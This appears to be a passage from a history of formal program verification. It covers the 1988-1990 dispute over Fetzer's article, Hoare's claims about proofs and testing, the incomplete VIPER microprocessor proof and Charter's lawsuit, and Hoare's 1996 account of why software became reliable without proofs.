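The ten included Donald Good, Susan Gerhart and David Gries, who had all published on verification, and Nancy Leveson, the software safety specialist. They said that many technical papers carefully set out the limits of proofs, and that Fetzer had cited hardly any of the field's literature. They also thought his argument would count equally against any research that studies programs without running them, including most of theoretical computer science. They called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They considered it dangerous because its "pretentious and ponderous style" might lead uninformed readers to take it seriously.

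The ten directed much of their anger at the journal. Its publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery, claimed to maintain professional standards, and they thought the editors had failed both the association's members and the public. They pointed out that the journal had other categories for expressions of opinion.

Fetzer called the signatories "The Gang of Ten" and compared them to religious zealots. He suggested they ride along on cruise missiles that reprogram themselves in flight, to show that people can verify such programs. More seriously, he replied that he had defined what he meant by verification, so conceptions that gave up the quest for certainty were not at issue. He admitted that the phrase "conclusive absolute verification" might not appear in print, but said the idea was in works by Hoare and Dijkstra that he had cited. He added that his argument undermined results in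 theoretical computer science only where people misunderstood their significance.

Peter Denning, the editor in chief, defended the way his editors had handled the article. The executive editor could have sent it to John Rushby, who handled dependable computing, or to Rob Kling, who handled the social aspects of computing. He chose Kling because Fetzer had presented the article as mainly about verification and social processes. Kling obtained reviews from four well-known computer scientists, and Fetzer revised the article four times before Kling recommended it. Denning said that this review process was more rigorous than the association's policy required.

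This answers the complaint about care better than the complaint about expertise. Most of Fetzer's article was about what a proof can establish about a machine, which was closer to Rushby's field than to Kling's. Denning did not say whether any of the four reviewers worked on verification. A reviewer who did might have asked Fetzer to discuss the papers the ten had in mind. Denning announced that Rushby was organising a special section on the field's best work, and credited Fetzer's article with prompting it.

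In his 1989 draft, McCarthy called the decision to publish a matter of editorial taste. He imagined an article arguing that aeroplanes were toys because, thirty years after the Wright brothers, they still could not cross the Atlantic. He thought the resulting controversy would have been entertaining but would not have advanced aviation.

Dobson and Randell blamed the advocates for overselling verification. The title of the article they wrote at the journal's invitation, "Program Verification: Public Image and Private Reality", suggests how both sides could be partly right. Specialists might have claimed less among themselves than outsiders thought they had.

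### What Hoare wrote

Hoare's 1969 paper contains two sentences, both quoted in the University at Buffalo course bibliography, that sound like a promise of certainty. In one, Hoare called programming "an exact science" and said that people could in principle work out all the consequences of executing a program from its text "by means of purely deductive reasoning". In the other, he said that once people had established the correctness of a program, its compiler and the computer's hardware "with mathematical certainty", they would be able to predict the program's results with a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

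The last phrase makes an exception for failures of the electronics. Since Hoare also expected certainty about the hardware, he presumably meant certainty about its design. The faulty memory cell that spoils the division of 17 by 5 would therefore not have refuted him.

The sentence about exact science also has a qualification that Fetzer's article left out, since Hoare wrote about the consequences of executing a program "in any given environment". Barwise copied the shortened version from Fetzer without checking the original. Richard Dudley pointed out the omission in a letter that Barwise published in February 1990, and Barwise admitted misquoting Hoare. Fetzer told him that earlier versions of the article had marked the omission with an ellipsis, which had somehow disappeared.

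Those four words make a difference. Suppose a program adds 9 and 8 to get x and then divides x by 5, on a small machine that cannot hold a number above 15. The result depends on how the machine treats numbers that are too large:

| What the machine does with 17 | Value of x | Result of dividing by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops without a result | none | none |
| Keeps the largest number it can hold | 15 | 3, remainder 0 |
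| Wraps round to zero after 15 | 1 | 0, remainder 1 |

The program text is the same in every row, so a reader can deduce the result only from the text and a description of the machine together.

Barwise replied that "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings in which a program runs or a mathematical description of them. If Hoare meant the physical surroundings, Fetzer's argument applies. If he meant a description, the claim is defensible, though only as useful as the description is accurate. Barwise did not think it important which one Hoare meant, but it affects whether Fetzer was attacking a straw man. The second reading fits the 1969 paper better, because Hoare said there that a proof applies only if the implementation conforms to the axioms.

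Fetzer and Barwise also quoted an August 1986 article in *Byte* in which Hoare called computers "mathematical machines" and programs mathematical expressions. Dudley noted that neither Fetzer nor Barwise had mentioned the next paragraph, which begins with "HOWEVER" in capitals. Hoare wrote there that these statements were general philosophical and moral principles, and that "all the actual evidence is against them". He added that computers, programs and even programmers were not as he had described them.

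Dudley concluded that Hoare was writing about what would work best in the future. He thought Fetzer had described this view fairly at the start of his article, by saying that Hoare wanted programming to become more like mathematics. But Dudley also thought the incomplete quotations had done readers a disservice.

### "There will be no bugs"

Hoare made his boldest claims in another essay, *Programming is an Engineering Profession* (1982). Oxford issued it as a monograph, and a version appeared in *IEEE Software* in April 1984. In that version Hoare described a large software project of the future. A chief programmer would agree a formal specification with the client. Programmers would prove that their code met it, and a highly paid checker would sign off both the code and the proof before anybody typed the code into a computer. Hoare explained that his description hardly mentioned bugs because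 "there will be no bugs".

He also argued that programmers gain little from tests. An engineer can test a machine in extreme heat and extreme cold and reasonably expect it to work at temperatures in between. A program that works for 0 and for 65,535 may still fail for any number between them, unless somebody proves it will not. If the proof is correct, Hoare wrote, "there was no need for the test in the first place", and the program will work correctly "forever after".

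Even Charles Martin, who argued against Fetzer online, called this view "folly", and Fetzer's argument does succeed against it. A test uses a real compiler and a real machine, so it may reveal faults in either that a proof about the program text cannot.

Like Hoare, McCarthy wanted to do without tests. He wrote in 1989 that the goal of verification was "to eliminate testing the program on cases". In *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* he had called it "a mathematical disgrace" that people debug programs at all, and in a 1981 note he traced his proposal to replace debugging with checked proofs back to 1960. But he also listed ways a verified program might still fail, including a broken machine and a mistaken specification.

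Hoare's essay also contains reservations. The finished program would have to go through its makers' tests, which were still needed because it would only "usually pass" them, and then through acceptance tests that the client had kept secret. Hoare wrote that nothing could possibly ever go wrong, and immediately added "What, never? Well hardly ever!", a joke from a Gilbert and Sullivan opera. When something did go wrong, an independent enquiry would find out who was responsible, and the customer would receive compensation. The manuals would explain how to recover from failures.

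Hoare compared the certainty that a program meets its specification to an engineer's assurance that a bridge will not fall down. An engineer who gives that assurance is very confident but does not claim to have proved a theorem about steel. Hoare promised too much about testing, but he did not promise that a proof would rule out every failure of a physical machine.

### The limits that other advocates had published

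Martin thought that specialists had known Fetzer's point for years. In an online exchange with Fetzer in February 1990, he quoted two books that were within reach of his desk.

One contained a 1985 chapter by Good, "Mechanical Proofs about Computer Programs", which the ten had recommended to readers in their letter. Good worked on Gypsy, a language and set of tools for writing and proving programs. He gave several reasons why a proved Gypsy program might not behave as expected:

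- The specification may describe the expected behaviour wrongly, or leave part of it out.
- Somebody may have assumed a false lemma without proving it.
- The proof tools, the compiler, the supporting software or the hardware may malfunction.

Good wrote that the mathematical approach "offers no absolutes".

The other book was *Formal Methods of Program Verification and Specification* (1982), by Berg and colleagues. They wrote that because hardware is subject to the laws of nature, there is no "bottom line" at which anyone can show that executing a program is guaranteed to have the desired effect. In their view, the best that people can do is prove a program correct for an abstract machine. Whether the theorem is true of a real computer depends on how well the hardware and software implement the abstract machine. Fetzer published a very similar conclusion six years later.

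Boyer and Moore were modest in a different way. They defined program verification as the use of mathematical techniques "to debug software and software specifications". Under that definition, a proof is a way to find mistakes.

The day before Martin quoted the two books, Fetzer had told him that his own target was Hoare's position, not the whole community, and that he was entitled to attack it without assessing "whatever 1001 other voices may have said". Fetzer also thought Martin contradicted himself by attacking Hoare while accusing Fetzer of attacking a straw man. George Mitchell, another participant, told Martin that he needed to show either that Hoare's position was not worth answering or that no later writer had adopted it.

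Hoare's position was worth answering, since he had founded much of the field. But Fetzer's article was titled *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, and its conclusion was about program verification in general. Martin read it several times and still took it to mean that verification itself was fatally flawed. A participant in an online discussion, Decot and Flame Bait (1990), went further, citing the article as a reason to doubt that anybody could write a program prover at all, although people were already using such software by then.

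Fetzer should have discussed the published limits, and quoting Good or Berg would have made his article much harder to misread. But the limits do not show that the field's public image was accurate. A prospective buyer of a verified product was unlikely to have read Good's chapter and more likely to have heard that somebody had proved the product correct.

### The Titanic effect

Outsiders' beliefs about a proof can affect how safe a system is, as De Millo and colleagues had warned in 1979. Designers often build in extra safeguards because they don't fully understand a system. Once they feel that the system is provably right, they tend to remove these safeguards, and when a failure does come it is "massive and uncontrolled". De Millo and colleagues called this the Titanic effect and said that the more strongly a designer believes a system cannot fail, the more severely it fails.

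They gave no measurements to support this, but it is easy to see how it could happen. Suppose that a fault occurs in 100 of every million runs of a program, and that a check in the program catches nine faults out of ten. A proof then removes nine-tenths of the faults. These figures are invented:

| Safeguards | Faults per million runs | Faults that nobody catches |
|---|---|---|
| Check only | 100 | 10 |
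| Proof only | 10 | 10 |
| Proof and check | 10 | 1 |

If the designers delete the check because they have a proof, they are no safer than before. They may be worse off, because people who expect no failures are less likely to have planned for one.

Hoare's division program could include such a check. The program loops forever if y is 0, so a careful programmer might have it report an error instead. If somebody proves that the rest of the system never supplies a zero, the check looks like wasted code. It is useful only when one of the proof's assumptions fails, for example because a memory fault has changed y to 0.

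The critics' evidence was the decision to leave special provisions for exceptions out of the programming language Euclid. They quoted its designers as saying that run-time errors "should not occur in verified programs", and ended the quotation there. In the rest of that sentence, from *Notes on the Design of Euclid*, Popek, Horning and colleagues said they knew of no efficient general way for software to recover from unforeseen hardware failures. They added that programmers could handle foreseen conditions with Euclid's ordinary features, and that most proposals for special provisions would make the language considerably more complicated.

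The designers of Euclid did not think that a proof made failure impossible either. They described an "obvious pitfall" in relying so heavily on verification, which was that a program proved correct could fail if the language's definition and its implementation disagreed. They tried to close such gaps. Euclid also let programmers mark any part of a program as "checked", which made the compiler add tests of the assertions there. If an assertion was false, the program would stop with a message. But these checks were meant to help people debug programs they had not finished verifying, so a programmer with a complete proof might well have left them out.

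Another decision, which the critics did not mention, fits their warning better. Before a program gives a variable its first value, the variable may contain whatever was last stored in that part of memory. A language can prevent this by setting every variable to a recognisable starting value. Popek and colleagues chose not to, for efficiency. They reasoned that if someone can prove a program correct without referring to the starting value, any starting value is acceptable. The reasoning is valid, but if the proof contains a mistake, the program may calculate with leftover data without anyone noticing.

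When the designers wrote their notes, nobody had yet written a sizable Euclid program. Euclid is therefore evidence that confidence in proofs can influence which safeguards people include, but it does not show that this harmed anyone.

### What each side had conceded by 1990

The ten admitted in their letter that verification had not yet achieved its goal of producing systems that their developers would publicly take responsibility for. Two of them, Mark Ardis and David Gries, debated with Fetzer at a computing conference in 1990. According to Fetzer, they rejected the claim that program verification should be the main way to assess software reliability in every phase of development. Martin also rejected it and complained about the wording, though he would have come closer to accepting a version about formal methods in general, which he took to include the mathematics of queues.

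Martin agreed that Fetzer was right to distinguish what people can deduce from what they can only learn by observation, and that verification had a public relations problem. He still thought the article was irresponsible and contained nothing new.

Fetzer now said that his target had been Hoare. He wrote that nobody would deny that deductive reasoning is indispensable for constructing programs, and suggested that he and Martin might not disagree much. But he maintained that the more modest views of verification had not been very visible before the debate. The passages from Good and Berg show that these views were in print, though Dobson and Randell's article supports Fetzer's claim that outsiders had not heard them.

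In *Retrospective*, written for the fortieth anniversary of his axioms, Hoare (2009) said, "My basic mistake was to set up proof in opposition to testing". He now regarded them as mutually supporting ways of gathering evidence that a program is correct.

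## What happened when a microprocessor was sold as proven correct?

While Fetzer and his opponents argued about what a proof could guarantee, British companies were marketing a microprocessor called VIPER ("verifiable integrated processor for enhanced reliability") with the claim that its design had been proved correct. John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott designed it at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a Ministry of Defence laboratory in Malvern, for systems whose failure could kill people. Specialists in Cambridge and Texas reported that the proof was incomplete, and in January 1991 a company that had invested in VIPER sued the ministry.

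### Why the designers wanted a proof

Ordinary microprocessors were hard to trust. *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991) mentions processors with the same part number that behaved differently because the manufacturer had revised the design. As with programs, nobody could test every case. Engineers often install three copies of a critical part in case one breaks, but the sociologist MacKenzie points out in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that this does not help if all three have the same design mistake. In 1986 a government advisory council suggested that proofs should eventually be compulsory for any computer system whose failure could cause more than ten deaths.

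The designers kept VIPER simple so that people could reason about it. It had few instructions and no interrupts, which are signals that make a processor leave its current task for another. It also stopped if an instruction was illegal, a sum was too large, or the memory took too long to respond.

### Four descriptions of one chip

With the methods of the 1980s, nobody could have proved in one step that VIPER's gates carried out its instructions. The designers therefore described the chip at four levels and planned to prove that each description agreed with the one above it:

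| Level | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Top | How each instruction changes the memory and the registers (small stores inside the processor) that a programmer can use |
| Major state | The phases of carrying out an instruction, such as fetching it or reading from memory |
| Block | The main parts of the chip, such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic unit, and how they connect |
| Gate | The individual logic gates, in enough detail for a manufacturer to make the chip |

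RSRE hired the University of Cambridge to do the upper part of the proof by machine. Avra Cohn did this work and discussed it in 1989 in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*. The next table shows what people had done to connect the levels by the time Brock and Hunt reviewed the project for NASA:

| Levels | Proof by hand | Proof by machine | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top and major state | Cullyer's, which relied on a faulty description | Cohn's, complete | |
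| Major state and block | None | None | |
| Top and block | None | Cohn's, incomplete | The designers read Cohn's results |
| Block and gate | None | None | Simulation, and engineering arguments about the arithmetic unit |

Cohn tried to connect the top level directly to the block level after she ran into technical problems with the major-state level. Her one complete proof was therefore no longer part of the argument that the gates were correct.

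### Cohn's two proofs

Cullyer took three weeks to write his proof with pencil and paper. Cohn took six months to repeat it in HOL, a proof assistant descended from Milner's Edinburgh LCF, and her proof had more than a million steps.

She found an error in Cullyer's major-state description. When the processor fetched a new instruction, the description checked whether the previous one was legal. Cullyer had missed this while writing his proof, which supports McCarthy's view that a computer should check such proofs. The chips did not have the fault, because the designers had written this description only for the proof.

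Despite its length, Cohn's machine proof did not show that the arithmetic unit was correct. Both descriptions used the same expression for the unit, and the proof did not cover what that expression did. If both had contained the same faulty unit, the proof would still have succeeded. Cohn wrote that VIPER could not usefully be called verified on the basis of this proof alone.

The block level did include the details of arithmetic. But RSRE had described it partly in formulas and partly in a diagram, so Cohn first had to turn the diagram into logic, with some guesswork. In her first attempt she swapped the names of two lines, and she deduced plausible results from the faulty version before she happened to notice the mistake. She then worked out what each instruction did to the registers at the block level, in a proof of several million steps. She still had to show that these results matched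 the top level.

Cohn did not complete the proof. In *Correctness properties of the Viper block model* (Cohn, 1988), she called it "partially completed" and warned against careless use of the word "verification". According to Brock and Hunt, she had limited resources and did not think the research results would justify the effort. She might also have needed the designers' detailed knowledge of the chip. In addition, HOL had no library of theorems about strings of bits.

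Addition shows why she needed such a library. The two levels described it differently, although both kept only the last 32 bits of the sum. Here is the same difference on a machine with 4-bit numbers:

| Step | Top level | Block level |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers to add | 1011 and 0110 | 1011 and 0110 |
| Lengthen each number by repeating its leftmost bit | 11011 and 00110 | not done |
| Add | 100001 | 10001 |
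| Keep the last four bits | 0001 | 0001 |

A person can see that the answers will always agree, because repeating the leftmost bit adds either 16 or nothing to a number, and adding 16 cannot change the last four bits of the sum. Making the same argument in HOL requires proving general theorems about bits first. For other instructions, the agreement between the levels was much less obvious.

Cohn gave her results to the designers, who found no obvious errors. She reported that the additions, subtractions and comparisons were "neither obviously correct nor incorrect". These operations most needed further study, and Hoare's division program consists almost entirely of them, so anyone who ran it on VIPER would have depended on them.

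### From blocks to gates

Pygott checked the lowest link, between the block description and the gate design, with a method he called "intelligent exhaustion". He simulated the two side by side and compared their outputs. Trying every input would have taken too long, so he marked inputs as "unknown" wherever their values made no difference.

A test pattern that leaves some inputs unknown can cover many combinations at once. For example, a gate that outputs 1 only if all eight of its inputs are 1 has 256 possible input combinations, but nine patterns cover them all. Eight of the patterns have a single 0, each in a different place, and unknowns everywhere else. The ninth has eight 1s. Every combination either contains a 0 or consists entirely of 1s, so correct outputs for all nine patterns amount to a proof that the gate works.

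Brock and Hunt accepted that the method could be as good as exhaustive testing, but only if somebody showed that the patterns covered every case. Nobody had shown this for the more than 6,000 patterns that VIPER needed.

Arithmetic was harder, because nearly every bit can affect the result. To check the carry from adding two n-bit numbers, the method needs roughly 2ⁿ⁺² patterns, which is about 64 for 4-bit numbers and 17 billion for 32-bit numbers. RSRE therefore checked the arithmetic unit in eight 4-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments that the slices would work together. Cohn's proof had assumed a complete 32-bit unit, which left a gap between it and the simulation.

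The simulator and HOL used different languages, which left another gap. RSRE had translated the block description from one to the other by hand, and nobody had proved that the two versions meant the same thing.

The simulation was still useful. Pygott reported that it uncovered errors in the early gate designs that ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed. Kershaw, in his foreword to Brock and Hunt's report, said that the method might reject a correct circuit but should never accept a wrong one. He admitted that it depended "too much on human assiduity for comfort". In August 1989 RSRE repeated the check on a later version, VIPER 1A, with a new technique called NODEN. NODEN confirmed all of the design except some comparators, which had too many inputs to check.

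### What Cohn thought "verified" should mean

More time and money could have closed most of these gaps, but Cohn also described limits that no amount of work on VIPER would remove. Like Smith, she said that no proof can cover the designers' intentions, and like Fetzer, that none can cover the physical chip. She reached both conclusions while doing a proof for a commercial product.

She also had practical objections to the word "verified". A proof covers only the behaviour that the top level describes, and VIPER's top level left out what happens when an operator resets the chip or the memory fails to respond. These were among the features that were supposed to make VIPER safe, but even a complete proof down to the block level could have left a mistake in them.

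The proofs were also only loosely connected to the chips. Manufacturers were already making the chips when Cohn began her first proof, and they seem to have worked from different documents. This is probably why the errors she found in the descriptions did not appear in the chips, but it also means that correcting a description did little to make the chips safer.

Cohn therefore wanted anyone who called a chip verified to state which levels the proof connected, which behaviour it left out, and what it assumed. She said she was no expert in reliability, but guessed that proofs as abstract as hers still contributed little to the safety of a whole system compared with staff training, mechanical parts and everything else that can fail. She insisted that this was a reason for more research on verification, not less.

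### The review for NASA

Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt worked at Computational Logic, a company in Austin, Texas. They interviewed the designers and the Cambridge researchers in April 1989. They concluded that VIPER had been verified only in the traditional sense, meaning that engineers had simulated it extensively and checked it informally. Before they would accept that VIPER was formally verified, they wanted at least:

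- a more rigorous method than intelligent exhaustion for the gates
- a proof that the whole arithmetic unit, and not just its slices, matched the block description
- the rest of Cohn's proof connecting the top and block levels
- a definition of whole numbers, and of arithmetic on them, in the top-level specification.

On a 4-bit machine, 5 + 4 gives 1001, which means 9 if every number is positive, but −7 if a leftmost 1 marks a negative number. VIPER was supposed to stop when a sum overflowed in this way. Its specification had a formula for the overflow signal but never mentioned negative numbers, so a programmer could not use the specification to prove that the signal appeared exactly when the answer was wrong.

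Cohn, whose work RSRE had paid for, had reached a conclusion similar to Brock and Hunt's, and MacKenzie reports that Cullyer wrote "agreed" repeatedly in the margins of a draft. This agreement matters because readers might suspect Brock and Hunt of criticising a rival unfairly. Computational Logic had its own verified processor, the FM8502, and they compared VIPER with it unfavourably throughout.

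In his foreword, Kershaw did not dispute the findings either. He wrote that careful informal argument, simulation and tests of real chips had made the designers confident that VIPER was correct. He cited Fetzer's point that nobody can strictly claim a proof of a physical device. He also said the team had put almost as much effort into guarding against breakdowns as into the design. Two VIPER 1A chips could run together and stop if their results differed. RSRE was also paying for a second, independent gate design in case the manufacturers' software introduced faults.

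### What the buyers had read

The public claims were much less careful than Kershaw's foreword:

| Who made the claim | What they claimed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cullyer and Pygott, 1987 | formal methods served "to prove that the gate-level realisations conform to this top-level specification" | A proof about the gates |
| Charter Technologies, December 1987 | VIPER had "a proof that the chip conforms" to its specification | A proof about the gates, let alone the physical chip |
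| *The Engineer*, February 1988 | VIPER was "mathematically proved to be free of design faults" | All of the above, and any treatment of resets or memory failures |

Cohn wrote that people could call a similar advertisement by another company false, depending on what "proven" meant. She warned that such claims could have catastrophic results if buyers took them to mean that the design could not fail.

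The claim about gates came from a technical paper by two of the designers, not from marketing departments. MacKenzie notes that they also made clear in the paper that part of the proof was unfinished. Other people left out this qualification when they repeated the claim. The same paper was therefore the source of both the public image and the private reality that Dobson and Randell had contrasted.

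### Threats and a lawsuit

The ministry had high hopes for VIPER at first. In April 1988, a minister told Parliament that he expected it to be in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988). Charter Technologies, a small English firm, had obtained a licence that January to sell software tools for VIPER. It also bought the right to develop and sell a system for building prototypes.

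VIPER attracted few customers. MacKenzie explains that buyers preferred processors they had used for years, even ones with known bugs, and that VIPER was too simple and slow for many purposes. Government policy prevented the ministry from requiring its suppliers to use the chip. By the time of the lawsuit, one defence project had adopted it.

The only civil customer was Teknis, an Adelaide company that was building a system to control signals and level crossings for Australia's railways. *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS* (Windley, 1990) relays a *Computer Weekly* article from 5 July 1990, which reported that Teknis was threatening to sue for misrepresentation. Teknis had worked with VIPER for 18 months before it learnt of the critical reports, and it wanted assurances that the technology would do what the ministry and Charter claimed. It also threatened Charter with legal action.

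Cohn had finished her critical report in May 1988, and RSRE had received it. Charter said nobody had shown it the report until mid-1989. Marconi, which was making prototype chips and had no commercial orders, was still waiting to see it in July 1990. A ministry spokesman told *Computer Weekly* that the dispute was "a matter of interpretation of the words" and that nothing was absolutely fail-safe. He could not say whether anyone at RSRE had looked at the reports.

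So Charter faced a possible lawsuit from a customer, while the ministry would not discuss the claim. Charter sought compensation informally, and then complained to members of Parliament and the press. In January 1991 it sued the Secretary of State for Defence in the High Court, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The ministry contested the case vigorously, but its written defence is confidential.

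### The minister's answer

On 23 May 1991, while the case was still pending, the MP Tam Dalyell asked whether the ministry would accept responsibility for deaths caused by errors in VIPER's design, and what it thought of its own "premature announcements" about the chip's reliability. Kenneth Carlisle replied for the ministry that theoreticians disagreed about whether VIPER was "proved" in a formal mathematical sense, but that this should not undermine the achievement (Hansard, 1991). He said VIPER was the first microchip designed to a formal mathematical specification, and that nobody had found an error in its design. The ministry still thought it was the best processor available for safety-critical work, he said, but no safety-critical system under the ministry's control was using it.

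Much of this was fair. Critics had found mistakes in the descriptions and gaps in the proof, but no fault in a VIPER chip. MacKenzie writes that people had checked the design to an unprecedented degree. That might have satisfied a buyer who only wanted a reliable processor.

But Charter had licensed a product whose selling point was the proof, and Carlisle was wrong to present the missing proof as a debate among theoreticians. Nobody disputed that Cohn had not finished the proof, or that no one had shown that Pygott's patterns covered every case. Seven weeks earlier, the ministry had issued a standard for safety-critical software that distinguished a formal proof from a "rigorous argument" of the kind mathematicians publish. The standard's guidance stated that a rigorous argument "is not a Formal Proof and is no substitute for it".

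When Dalyell asked again on 20 June, this time about Charter by name, Carlisle had nothing to add, according to Hansard. By then Charter had run out of money. It went into liquidation before the case came to court, and no judge ever ruled on the claim. In another answer in Hansard, Carlisle said that the liquidators had made no representations to the ministry.

### What a court would have had to decide

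In 1987 MacKenzie and his colleagues Peláez and Fleck had predicted that a court might soon have to decide what counts as a mathematical proof. They reasoned that mathematicians had changed their minds about this before. In the nineteenth century, for example, Cauchy and others rejected arguments that their predecessors had accepted. MacKenzie and his colleagues expected similar disagreements once companies and regulators had money or safety at stake.

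*The fangs of the VIPER* (MacKenzie, 1991) argued that the controversy revealed a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. Under the strict definition that Boyer and Moore used, only a formal proof counts, and VIPER did not have one. After the lawsuit ended, Martyn Thomas, who ran the software company Praxis, defended the chip by rejecting this definition. He said that it would leave most of mathematics unproven, and that the social processes mathematicians rely on were good enough for him. Thomas was defending a product that its makers had sold as verified with an argument close to the one De Millo and colleagues had used in 1979 to attack program verification.

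Thomas was right that an informal proof can be a good one, but it still has to deal with every case, even if it leaves routine steps to the reader. A judge who accepted Thomas's definition would have had to ask whether anyone had given a convincing argument for VIPER's additions and subtractions, or for the coverage of the 6,000 patterns. The designers had careful arguments for parts of this, and Kershaw believed they were enough. Cohn, who had looked at the arithmetic more closely than anyone else outside RSRE, was not sure.

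The court would also have had to decide questions unrelated to logic, and a judge could have settled the case on any of them without defining "proof". In English law, a misrepresentation is a false statement that leads somebody to make a contract, so Charter would have had to show what it was told before it signed and that it relied on this. But Charter had printed the claim of proof in its own brochure in December 1987, a month before the date *Computer Weekly* gives for its licence, and the designers' paper had disclosed that the proof was unfinished. To recover its losses, Charter would also have had to link them to the claim, although VIPER had sold badly for other reasons.

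The forecast was therefore only partly right. A dispute over a proof led to a lawsuit within four years, but most of the dispute concerned work that nobody had finished. MacKenzie himself notes that no one publicly challenged the strict definition, as applied to VIPER, before or during the lawsuit.

MacKenzie also predicted that people would eventually go to court over the rules of logic inside formal proofs. HOL, for example, uses the law of the excluded middle, which holds that either a statement or its negation must be true. Some mathematicians reject this law for infinite collections. Nobody had yet objected to a proof about a computer for this reason, but he thought somebody would once enough money depended on the result.

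## How did software become dependable without proofs?

While specialists argued about the value of program proofs, most programmers went on writing software without them. In March 1996 Tony Hoare spoke about the results at a conference on formal methods, the use of mathematical logic to design and check computer systems. In his paper, *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (Hoare, 1996), he tried to explain why software was so much more reliable than people had predicted.

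### What Hoare conceded

Hoare quoted rough estimates that professional programmers deliver between one and ten errors per thousand lines of code. At that rate, a telephone system with ten million lines would contain 10,000 to 100,000 errors, any of which could in principle disrupt the whole system. In the 1970s it was reasonable to expect such errors to limit the size of programs. But by 1996 telephone companies were running tens of millions of lines continuously and making thousands of changes a year. Hoare admitted that program correctness was a "far less serious" problem than predicted, and that hardly any software had a formal proof.

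Hoare gave most of the credit to practices that engineers use in every industry. One was review, in which designers had to explain to their colleagues why they were confident in a design, and rework it if the colleagues were not satisfied. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis would have recognised this as a social process, although they had doubted that anyone would study arguments about production software. Hoare thought it was much easier to find a bug in a line of reasoning than in a line of code, because a line of reasoning depends on at most two earlier ones, while a line of code may depend on every other line in the system.

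Hoare had also changed his mind about testing. Dijkstra had pointed out that tests can reveal bugs but never show that there are none. Hoare answered that testing is a check on the methods that produced a program as well as on the program itself. When a factory finds a faulty product, its managers look for the cause in the production line. Similarly, if a program passes very severe tests at the first attempt, its programmers probably work carefully, and the untested parts are probably good too.

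Many programmers fix each bug and carry on. Hoare explained why this works by comparing bugs to two kinds of mosquito. People find and swat the kind that bites immediately, and they can live with the kind that hardly ever bites. Most customers use a program in the same few ways, so once programmers have fixed the errors those customers run into, the remaining errors seldom matter.

Hoare supported this with a crude calculation. Suppose that programmers find 100 errors a year in a mature system, each so rare that it would not turn up again for 5,000 years. The system must then contain about 500,000 such errors (100 × 5,000). If the programmers fixed every error they found and introduced no new ones, they would remove 100,000 in a thousand years and lower the error rate by only 20%.

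Hoare called the division of bugs into two kinds a conjecture and wanted researchers to test it. The argument also depends on people finding bugs by accident, but an attacker looks for rare errors deliberately and can exploit the same one every day.

Programmers also over-engineered their software, much as an engineer might make a beam twice as strong as necessary. They checked for situations they believed could not arise. They also wrote programs called software audits, which looked for implausible records in a running system and reset them to safe values. In some systems, audits lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months. Audits suited telephone exchanges, where a lost record could go unnoticed, but Hoare would not have recommended them for air traffic control. He also warned that nobody knew how many errors the extra code caused.

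### What theory contributed

Hoare still thought programmers owed a great deal to research on proofs, even if they never wrote one. His main example was structured programming, in which programmers use loops and tests instead of instructions that jump to another part of the program. Many programmers had been proud of their skill with jumps. According to Hoare, IBM's senior managers adopted structured programming after learning of a theorem by Böhm and Jacopini, which showed that anything a program does with jumps can be done without them.

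Research on proofs also explained why programs without jumps are easier to understand. A straightforward proof with assertions always works for them, while a program with jumps needs a more complicated one. Hoare gave no references for the IBM story, and programmers might have given up jumps anyway. But his general point is plausible, because programmers who never prove anything can still benefit from a language whose designers had proofs in mind.

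He advised researchers to use proofs where testing works worst, such as in the parts of a system that coordinate simultaneous activities or recover from failures. Errors there may depend on exact timing and go unnoticed for years.

### How many people had software errors killed?

As evidence that the danger had been smaller than people feared, Hoare cited a count of deaths by MacKenzie, the sociologist who wrote about VIPER. Hoare wrote that there had been several thousand deaths, of which software errors explained "only ten or so", mostly of cancer patients who received the wrong dose of radiation. These figures do not match MacKenzie's table, which covers deaths up to the end of 1992:

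| Main cause related to the computer | Deaths | Deadliest case |
|---|---|---|
| Physical fault or radio interference | 48 | Crashes of American military helicopters, 22 (disputed) |
| Software error | 30 | Failure to intercept an Iraqi missile in 1991, 28 |
| Problems in how people and computers worked together | 988, plus "tens" of cancer patients | An American warship shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, 290 |
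| Too little information | 9 | Sudden acceleration of a car, possibly 2 |
| **Total** | **1,075, plus "tens"** | |

In 1994 MacKenzie published a count of deaths in computer-related accidents. He went through every issue of *Software Engineering Notes*, a newsletter in which the computer scientist Peter Neumann had collected reports of computer failures, and looked for an official inquiry or independent investigation of each case. He usually included a case if he was unsure. His total was 1,100 ± 1,000. A stricter definition of a computer-related accident could reduce it to about 100. Correcting for unreported deaths might double it, because the newsletter relied mostly on the English-language press, which seldom covered a single death in a factory.

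Software errors account for about 3% of the deaths in the table, but a single event could change this percentage. Of the 30 deaths, 28 happened in one attack. The other two were patients treated with the Therac-25, a radiation machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the machine gave six known massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. A later list by eWeek includes 225 deaths in a 1997 Korean airliner crash, because a software problem had impaired a radar that could have prevented the crash. Whether those deaths belong in the second row or the third is a matter of judgement.

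MacKenzie also suspected that investigators miss software errors, which leave no broken part in the wreckage. Reporting is also poor in medicine. A 2018 Gresham College lecture on computer-related harm estimated that serious adverse events of all kinds in British health care exceeded the official figure of 10,800 a year.

The count suggests that program proofs would have prevented few of the known deaths. The cancer patients in the third row received too little radiation because staff applied a correction that the software had already made. The program could have met its specification and still contributed to their deaths.

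But the death count is weak evidence that software was safe without proofs. MacKenzie did not compare the deaths with the number of people who relied on computers, and fear of computers may have prevented some accidents. He concluded that people who believe computers are dangerous may make them safer, according to a reader's notes on the article, *MacKenzie (1994), "Computer-related accidental death"* (2018).

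### Methods that prove less

Companies did adopt some formal methods, but mostly ones that computers can carry out with little help. John Harrison, who worked on verification at Intel, wrote in *Theorem Proving for Verification* (2008) that proofs are harder to automate in logical languages that can express more. He thought industry had had the most success with highly automated methods that used fairly simple languages.

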